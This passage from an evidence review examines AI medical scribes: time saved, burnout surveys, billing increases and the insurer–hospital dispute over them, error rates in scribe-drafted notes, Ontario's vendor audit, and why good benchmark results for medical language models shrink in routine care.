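The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic institutions. It did not assign scribes at random. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time.

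Clinicians who got a scribe went from 2.68 to 2.57 hours of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of about 7 minutes. Those without one went from 2.55 to 2.66 hours, a rise of about 7 minutes. The difference between these changes was about 13 minutes before statistical adjustment and 16.0 minutes (interval 13.7 to 18.3), or 10%, after it. About half of the unadjusted saving came from the comparison group spending more time on documentation. It is right to count that half if documentation was becoming more burdensome for everybody, but not if the groups were changing differently for some other reason.

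Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than documentation time did. Clinicians may have spent the difference on other work in the record, such as answering patients' messages. After-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

These clinicians averaged only about 27 visits a week, so the 16 minutes was not a daily saving for them, as many accounts describe it. If a visit takes half an hour, they had 13.5 scheduled hours a week and saved about 27 minutes a week. A clinician who sees patients all day, five days a week, would save about 80 minutes a week.

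Clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more visits a week than expected, an increase of 1.7%. In the unadjusted figures, visits fell in both groups, but less among clinicians with a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that the scribe added $167 a month in revenue per clinician at Medicare's rates (interval $87 to $248). This is about $79 for each extra visit, so the extra visits alone could explain most or all of the added revenue.

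Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, but only 32% of those with a scribe used it that much. The frequent users may be the people it suits best, so the rest might not save as much time by using it more. A doctor who dictates quickly, for example, may be right not to use it.

### The savings on one scale

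These studies report time in different units, so the last column of this table converts each result to time per day, assuming a day with eight scheduled hours and 20 visits.

| Study | Reported saving in note-writing time | Percentage | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, DAX | 5 seconds per note (not significant) | 1.7% | 2 minutes |
| UCLA, Nabla | 23 seconds per note | 9.5% | 8 minutes |
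| Five institutions | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 10% | 16 minutes |
| Wisconsin | 0.36 hours per day | Not reported | 22 minutes |
| Hawaii, frequent users only | 1.5 minutes per appointment | 21% | 30 minutes |

Nabla and the scribes in the *JAMA* study cut documentation time by almost the same percentage, but the scribes in the *JAMA* study saved twice as many minutes. The UCLA doctors spent about 90 minutes on 20 notes, while the clinicians at the five institutions spent about 160 minutes on documentation in eight scheduled hours. To estimate its savings from a percentage, a clinic therefore needs to know how long its clinicians spend on notes now.

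The Hawaii result is the largest, and it is also the least reliable. The study had no comparison group and counted only clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. (At UCLA, doctors with no scribe also became 7% faster during the trial.)

Human scribes can save more time than AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes reduced documentation time by 36%. But they cost far more. UW Health reports that after its trial the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. This is the clearest case of an AI scribe cutting costs, but only an organisation that already pays for human scribes can save money this way.

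### Large falls in burnout, and who answered the survey

The most widely quoted burnout figures come from surveys without a comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports that the share of clinicians with burnout at six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. UCSF's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* cites a study of more than 1,400 clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare in which the share fell from 51% to 29%.

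Surveys like these can overstate the benefit. People tend to volunteer for a new tool when paperwork is at its worst, and some of them would have felt better a month later anyway. Volunteers also expect the tool to help, and may report that it did. Those who dislike it may stop answering. In the survey of six health systems, 451 clinicians enrolled but the analysis included only 263. If burnout did not change among the other 188, it would have fallen by 7.6 percentage points across everyone who enrolled, instead of 13.1.

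The Hawaii pilot compared clinicians' impressions with computer logs. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week in the record outside clinic hours. Afterwards, six did. But the logs of frequent users showed that their after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which could also be due to chance.

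*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Duke University in which 160 volunteers tried two scribes in turn. Burnout fell with both, but every participant had a scribe, so the trial is good evidence only about which product clinicians preferred.

The randomised trials at UCLA and Wisconsin are much better evidence, because randomisation should spread clinicians who would have felt better anyway evenly between the groups. The Wisconsin trial also had a survey completion rate of 99.7%, so missing answers can't explain its result. But both trials recruited clinicians who were willing to use a scribe, and the clinicians knew whether they had one. Some of the difference between groups may reflect relief at getting the tool or disappointment at having to wait for it.

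*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that included 13 studies of scribes, pooled the results on burnout. The average effect is probably favourable, but the range of effects to expect in a new setting included the possibility of no benefit. A hospital that buys a scribe therefore can't count on it to reduce burnout.

### Feeling better without saving much time

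Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout. The DAX result supports this, and scribes may also relieve burnout by reducing mental effort. Without a scribe, a doctor has to listen, remember and type at once, or reconstruct ten conversations at the end of the day. Checking a draft may take nearly as long but is much less demanding.

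On a 20-point scale, clinicians in Hawaii rated how rushed they felt at 6.1, down from 14.6, and mental demand at 6.6, down from 12.3. Ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described less stress and more attention to the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took the scribe away. Novelty could explain some of this enthusiasm, but the effect on exhaustion did not fade during the trial.

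If this explanation is right, time saved is a poor measure of a scribe's value to clinicians, and a hospital could waste the benefit by filling that time with more patients.

### How a fuller note raises the bill

American doctors bill most office visits at one of a few levels, according to how complex their decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a man comes in about a sore knee, and his doctor also changes his medicine for high blood pressure. The AI scribe records both problems, but the doctor might have left one out. Including both in the note may qualify the visit for level 4 instead of level 3, which pays perhaps $10 to $40 less.

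For hospital stays, insurers usually pay a fixed sum for each type of admission, with higher tiers for patients who have complications or other illnesses. One extra diagnosis in the record can move the stay into a higher tier. Some hospitals also use a separate kind of AI to search the finished record for diagnoses they could bill for.

Vendors now advertise this extra revenue, and one claims $13,000 per clinician. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) cites a study in which scribes were associated with $3,044 more billable work per physician per year. At $30 per billing level, that would equal about 100 visits a year, or two a week, billed one level higher, though some of the increase may come from extra visits.

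### The insurers' $2.3 billion

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, announced that AI in hospital billing was driving up costs. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing* puts the amount at about $2.3 billion, with $663 million from hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion from outpatient care. The association says only that this money "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. Its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence, did the analysis.

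The accompanying brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covers only inpatient claims. It contains neither the $2.3 billion figure nor a method for calculating it, but it does contain evidence of heavier coding. In the tenth of hospitals where coding rose fastest, the share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. The researchers chose the first group for its fast growth, which accounts for some of the difference.

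Their main example is anaemia from blood loss in women giving birth:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, hospitals with fast growth | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues argue that if so many more women had really lost a dangerous amount of blood, many more would have needed transfusions. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) replied, in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation. He is right that a woman can have anaemia without needing a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also began at half the rate of the others, as expected if they had been missing cases, but their rate kept rising after they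 caught up.

An insurer's audit provides stronger evidence of overbilling. At one hospital system, the diagnosis rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024, and the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria. If that share held for all the 2024 cases, the true rate that year was below about 4.7%. The hospital system may therefore have missed a few cases in 2022, but it was billing for far too many in 2024. But the insurer had picked an extreme case and had an interest in the result.

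The link to AI is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues rely mostly on timing, since hospitals adopted the technology in the same years that coding rose. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* adds that the researchers looked at hospitals known to use AI, then found others nationwide with the same billing patterns. If the estimate counts a hospital as an AI user because its bills rose, it will wrongly include increases with other causes. It also combines scribes with billing software, so the $2.3 billion is not the cost of scribes alone.

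### Six health systems without a comparison group

Trilliant Health, a research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies, studied office visits, where scribes are most common, at six health systems that had announced they were using them. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones.

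Much of this increase probably wasn't due to scribes. Most clinics adopted them only towards the end of the period, and new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a level. Trilliant's earlier research found that across physician offices, the share of existing patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The study didn't compare these health systems with similar ones that had no scribes, so it can't separate the effect of scribes from this general rise.

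Trilliant favours the innocent explanation that doctors used to bill too little, because they left things out of their notes or feared accusations of fraud, and that scribes now capture the work they do. This is plausible, and the Wisconsin trial gives it some support. Professional coders there scored how well the billed diagnoses matched the documentation, giving AI-drafted notes 6.87 out of 10 and other notes 5.94. But that score compares the bill with the note, so it would not reveal a note that exaggerated what the doctor did.

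Trilliant also argues, less convincingly, that fraud is unlikely because it would require vendors, or doctors at unrelated health systems, to conspire. Vendors that market their software to hospitals as a way to raise revenue all have the same reason to make it favour higher billing codes, and need not conspire. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the tools are better at following billing rules and "potentially pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how their makers tune them.

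### Underbilled before, or overbilled now?

Both sides in this dispute have money at stake. Insurers pay the bills, and some now use software to reduce payments for high-level visits without reading the notes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objects to this practice. It also says that insurers exaggerate how sick their members are when that brings in more money, and cites an estimate that this contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The accusation may be fair, but it isn't evidence about whether hospitals overbill.

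The AHA mainly argues that patients are sicker, citing a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. That index is calculated from the same disputed billing categories, so heavier coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. An ageing population also can't easily explain why one group of hospitals tripled its anaemia diagnoses in three years.

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told a conference that the truth is "probably somewhere in between". The best test would be to compare recordings of visits with the resulting notes and bills. Auditors who did not know which visits had used a scribe would decide what bill each visit justified. If most of the higher bills were correct and the old ones too low, the increase would reflect more accurate billing. The recordings needed for such audits are often missing, although Trilliant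 says the evidence already exists. Nabla doesn't store audio, and in Hawaii Abridge deleted recordings after 30 days. Researchers would have to arrange to keep them, with patients' consent.

Randomised trials could also help by reporting the billing level of every visit, which would show how much of the increase scribes cause. *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026) describes a study, led by Neprash and her colleague Paige Nong, of Medicare claims before and after health systems adopted scribes. The study is due for completion in December 2026. It should show how much money comes from extra visits and how much from heavier coding, but claims alone can't show whether the heavier coding is accurate.

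Patients and employers pay more under either explanation, through premiums, deductibles and charges per visit. DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects the cost of treating patients in employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027, with AI coding tools the fastest-growing cause. If doctors underbilled for years, insurers presumably set their fees based on those lower bills. Insurers could now pay less for each billing level, which would hold down spending but cut the income of doctors who still write their own notes.

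## How accurate are the notes that AI scribes write?

Drafts by AI scribes often contain mistakes, and a few are dangerous. When physicians at one American health system checked drafts from their own visits, they found that about one in 20 contained an error that could seriously harm the patient. Clinicians have to correct such errors before they sign, but there is very little evidence on how many they miss.

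### Four mistakes in one note

Suppose a woman phones her doctor about a cough. She mentions that she is allergic to penicillin and that her husband has just started on insulin. The doctor says he can't listen to her chest over the phone, and prescribes the antibiotic doxycycline for five days. The scribe drafts a note with four mistakes:

| Kind of error | In the conversation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
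| Hallucination | No examination took place | "Chest clear on examination" |
| Omission | She is allergic to penicillin | Nothing about allergies |
| Wrong fact | Doxycycline for five days | Doxycycline for 15 days |
| Wrongly included matter | Her husband uses insulin | She uses insulin |

The missing allergy may be the most dangerous of these, because the next doctor could prescribe penicillin.

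Researchers don't all sort errors the same way, so counts of each kind don't match exactly from one study to the next. Some would call the insulin error a wrong fact, because the note attaches a true statement to the wrong person.

### Physicians' ratings of 356 drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use a scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts and scored each error by the risk it would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm).

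| Error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrongly included matter | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased content | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error, and some had more than one. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another listed diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors. Omissions were the most common problem. Hallucinations were twice as likely to be serious, though that difference could be due to chance.

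At a rate of 5.3%, a doctor with 20 visits a day would get about one draft a day with a serious error. The true rate may have been higher, because the physicians checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it's missing. But scribes may have improved since 2024.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

A newer audit used transcripts instead of memory. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. They took 57 recordings of British doctors talking to actors and 45 visits from a collection of US examples, and wrote the other 40 consultations themselves. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565. Language models then did the checking:

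1. One model went through each note 12 times, usually looking for a single kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them as important enough to examine.
2. Two models from different companies compared each of these with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a possible error whenever they could defend doing so.
3. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

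This process left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many findings were repeats, so there were roughly 265 distinct errors.

Some of the errors were alarming. One scribe recorded a patient's ibuprofen as nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A hospital relying on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two scribes included physical examinations in their notes of phone calls, and several notes listed tests as done when the doctor had only planned them.

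Some of the errors occurred because the scribes had no access to patient records, which they often have in clinics. When one patient's name was inaudible, for example, a scribe gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Errors other than invented names, sexes and dates appeared in 24.8% of notes.

Two physicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the models had decided. One of them, an author of the study, confirmed 20 of 21 errors, and the other, who had no part in it, confirmed all 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the possible errors in their samples that the models had rejected. Either the audit left out many real errors, or physicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected mistake. (Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, so he may gain if hospitals want more checks. The study's prompts and results are public, which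 makes it easier to trust.)

### Why the same notes can fail 28% or 97% of the time

Fox and colleagues also reviewed the possible errors in 115 of the notes under different standards. The notes, transcripts and possible errors stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
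| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A single change of instruction raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%. Neither figure is the true rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error, such as text under the wrong heading. Under the lenient instruction, Claude accepted 88.5% of cases of misplaced text, while the strict panel accepted 4.3%. Misplaced text is usually harmless, but a doctor who checks "Allergies" may miss an allergy that the scribe put under "Social history".

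The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted by sentence or by note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. The same errors counted by note would give a much higher rate, and a company could honestly advertise either number.

Different standards also explain an apparent conflict about omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits but only 23.1% in Fox's. Yet Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor's 18%. The models Fox and colleagues used accepted 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and other measured values but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A wrong dose is easy to prove from a transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement.

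A note can also match the conversation and still be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, simulated patients spoke through interpreters who made 20 planned mistakes. One scribe's notes included 11 of the mistakes, and another's included 12. An audit that compared the notes only with the interpreter's words would have missed these errors.

### Human notes contain errors too

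Fox's audit included no notes by clinicians, so a clinic considering a scribe can't tell from the audit whether its notes would get worse.

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians in a study published in April 2026. Both groups worked from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who had written them. The clinicians scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

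The Hospitalist gives the scores for back pain, where the gap was especially large, and epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives those for two other cases:

| Case | Clinicians (out of 50) | AI scribes (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The gaps were wider when there was background noise or the speaker wore a mask. The scores measure quality, so they don't show how many notes contained an error. The comparison also favoured the clinicians, who could give a recording their full attention instead of taking notes while examining a patient. The researchers' contracts kept them from reporting results for individual products, so a hospital can't use the study to choose one.

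*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a much smaller study in an outpatient clinic, compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. This time the scribe's notes scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians'. They were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. These clinicians wrote their notes as part of ordinary work, which may be why they did worse than those in the Veterans study. In 710 emergency visits described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults but worse for children.

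In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, some of whom work for Suki, compared notes by a Suki scribe with physicians' notes on the same visits. Fox and colleagues report that reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The physicians' true rate was probably lower, because if a doctor feels a tender abdomen and writes it down without saying so aloud, the finding would look like a hallucination to anyone who has only the recording.

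The fairest test would compare the note a clinician signs after editing a scribe's draft with the note the same clinician would have written without a scribe. According to The Hospitalist, Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier audit of five scribes, said no current research examines the edited note "that would actually go into the chart".

### Ontario's 20 approved vendors

In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published an audit of the province's use of AI. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes a review of how Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, chose the vendors from which clinicians can buy AI scribes. The agency had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. All 20 vendors that the agency approved had made errors:

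- Nine vendors' scribes hallucinated. Some notes included referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or the finding "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

These figures count vendors, each of which submitted two notes. If nine vendors' scribes hallucinated, between nine and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained a hallucination. The omission rate is 85% if it counts every scribe with an omission in at least one note, and 30% if it counts only those with omissions in both. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a presentation by Spence, gives only the 30% figure.

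Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in a vendor's score, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20. Vendors processed the recordings themselves and sent in the notes, so they could have made several attempts and submitted the best. They did have to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Doctors received guidelines on reviewing the drafts, but the software didn't have to make them confirm that they had done so.

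Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to examine whether it could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes, and to consider live demonstrations. The minimum scores are probably the most useful change, because even if accuracy carried more weight, a vendor could make up for poor notes with points for a large local office.

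The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred only in testing and that doctors always review the notes, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. The test recordings were simulated, but the province then approved these vendors to sell scribes for use with real patients. Spence said her doctor had used an AI scribe during a recent visit.

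Other critics objected that the tests were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant, said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that the audit did not look at current use. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, made a similar point in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026). They are right that nobody should treat Ontario's figures as current error rates. But the objection doesn't excuse the procurement, since the agency approved the products on the results it had at the time. The notes that Fox and colleagues collected in summer 2026 also still contained wrong drugs and invented findings. A later national programme, which offered funded licences to up to 10,000 Canadian clinicians, did include live demonstrations.

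### What clinicians change before they sign

Crawford, Falk and Li all rely on the clinician's review to catch errors, and review can help. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's errors are probably harder to spot, because it tends to write a sensible sentence whether or not it is true, while dictation software often produces obvious nonsense when it mishears a word.

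In the UC Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor measured editing in 960 notes. The physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The physicians may have read the unedited notes and found nothing to correct, since most of the drafts they rated had no errors. But if serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated ones, about eight of the 143 went into patients' records with a serious error. The number may be smaller, because physicians were presumably less likely to edit good drafts.

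Heavy editing doesn't prove that a doctor checked a note carefully, because a doctor can rewrite half of it for style and still leave in a wrong dose. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) estimates that clinicians made at least one edit that nothing in the scribe's input supported in more than 45% of 30,000 visits. Some of these edits probably added things the doctor saw or thought but never said. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that 28 of 207 clinicians edited far more than the rest, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

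Clinicians may also focus their checking on the wrong parts of a note. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* that clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, which covers the diagnosis and what to do next. But the largest group of errors in Fox's audit concerned allergies and lists of medicines, which often appear elsewhere in the note.

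Complaints are a poor guide to how many errors scribes make. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, sent through their scribe's app. The 470 doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits, and 415 of them never commented. At the UC Davis rate, about 2,700 of the visits would have had a draft with a serious error. Most doctors probably correct mistakes without reporting them. Among the safety-related comments, problems with medicines were the largest group.

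Doctors' own impressions have a similar weakness, because they can include only the errors that the doctors notice. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe is highly accurate, although it once recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. He corrected that error, and he may be right about the scribe in general. But junior clinicians in the study that Ashoo described found fewer than one in six of the hallucinations in a model's medical text.

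Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the note still reads well without the missing fact. Invented details that sound precise, such as a calendar date for "last December", are also easy to overlook. Doctors can make some errors less likely during the visit. Li repeats important details back to the patient, and other physicians spell out drug names for the scribe.

Software can do part of the checking, but it also misses many omissions, so for now finding them is mostly up to the doctor. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which models that compared notes with transcripts were good at detecting added or altered content but not much better than chance at detecting missing facts. The most sensitive method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones.

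If a doctor gets one draft a day with a serious error and catches nine out of ten, she will still sign a note with a serious error about every two weeks. Catching more would take time, and Nabla's scribe saved only 23 seconds per note at UCLA. Nobody knows whether catching nine out of ten is realistic. Researchers could find out by having clinicians see actors posing as patients during an ordinary working day, planting known errors in the scribe's drafts, and counting how many remain in the signed notes.

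## Why do good test results often fail to carry over to routine care?

A test usually gives a model a complete case and scores its answer directly. In a clinic, information is missing, clinicians leave the tool unused or ignore its good advice, and most patients would have recovered anyway. These effects multiply, so a large lead in a test can shrink to a very small average benefit for patients.

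### Cases that somebody has already completed

Researchers need cases with a known answer, so they tend to choose patients with full records and a clear problem. Sivanathan and colleagues give several examples. Google's AMIE interviewed 100 real urgent care patients before their appointments, but clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and each patient had to have a single main complaint, speak English and use a computer. Another system outperformed doctors on emergency cases, but its developers took the patients' histories from discharge summaries and left out patients with incomplete records. Such choices are reasonable in early research, but they exclude the patients a model is most likely to get wrong. Of 519 evaluations of language models published up to early 2024, only 5% used data from real patient care.

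Missing facts can lower a model's score a lot. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored between 0.86 and 0.91 out of 1 when it had the whole case, but between 0.58 and 0.69 when it had only part of the case and couldn't ask for more.

Some models are also poor at questioning patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient in 60 hard cases. The residents diagnosed 48% of cases correctly and the models 27%, and the residents needed about 40% fewer turns. But Microsoft's MAI-DxO beat doctors in a similar exercise.

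### The Oxford study of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when an ordinary person has to describe the case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on what the patient should do, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

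The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to get help from one of three models or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
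| Model mentioned one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person then named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

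Some people left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the difference.

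Even more information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than half of those mentions can have reached the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were hardly able to pick out the relevant ones from the models' suggestions.

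Adam Mahdi, one of the senior authors, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". This is more accurate for diagnosis than for deciding what to do, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in diagnosis between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had an easier task.

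Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while people using them scored under 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but their scores were unrelated to how hard real people found each scenario. This is a reason for caution about any result that depends on simulated patients, including the one in *MedRoundsQA*.

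### Which of these failures do clinicians share?

Clinicians should be much less likely to leave out important facts, because finding them is part of their job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors reached the finally accepted diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A doctor who has talked to the patient therefore usually has most of the information a model needs.

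In routine care, a doctor may not tell the model that a patient's headache came on suddenly. The doctors in the NOHARM study typically sent the model one message per case, and a doctor who never asked how the headache started can't pass that detail on.

Like laypeople, doctors in NOHARM and clinicians in the Kenyan trial often failed to use good suggestions, though probably for different reasons. A layperson often can't tell which of two suggestions is right, while a doctor may ignore a suggestion because she already feels sure. Clearer wording might therefore help laypeople but do little for doctors.

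The finding that people did no better with a model than without one doesn't apply directly to doctors, because in studies on test cases doctors have on average done slightly better with a model.

### Drafted replies that clinicians don't use

American patients wrote an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. The medical record company Epic offers software that drafts a reply to each message.

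Replies to patient messages drafted by a language model did well in a test at NYU Langone Health. For *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated 344 replies without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. *AI on par with humans in drafting MyChart messages, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or tone. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals in the same health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they got in their ordinary work.

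One likely reason is that a good draft reply may still not be what a particular doctor wants to send. Physicians in the test hardly agreed on which drafts were usable (0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The software also drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages got no reply.

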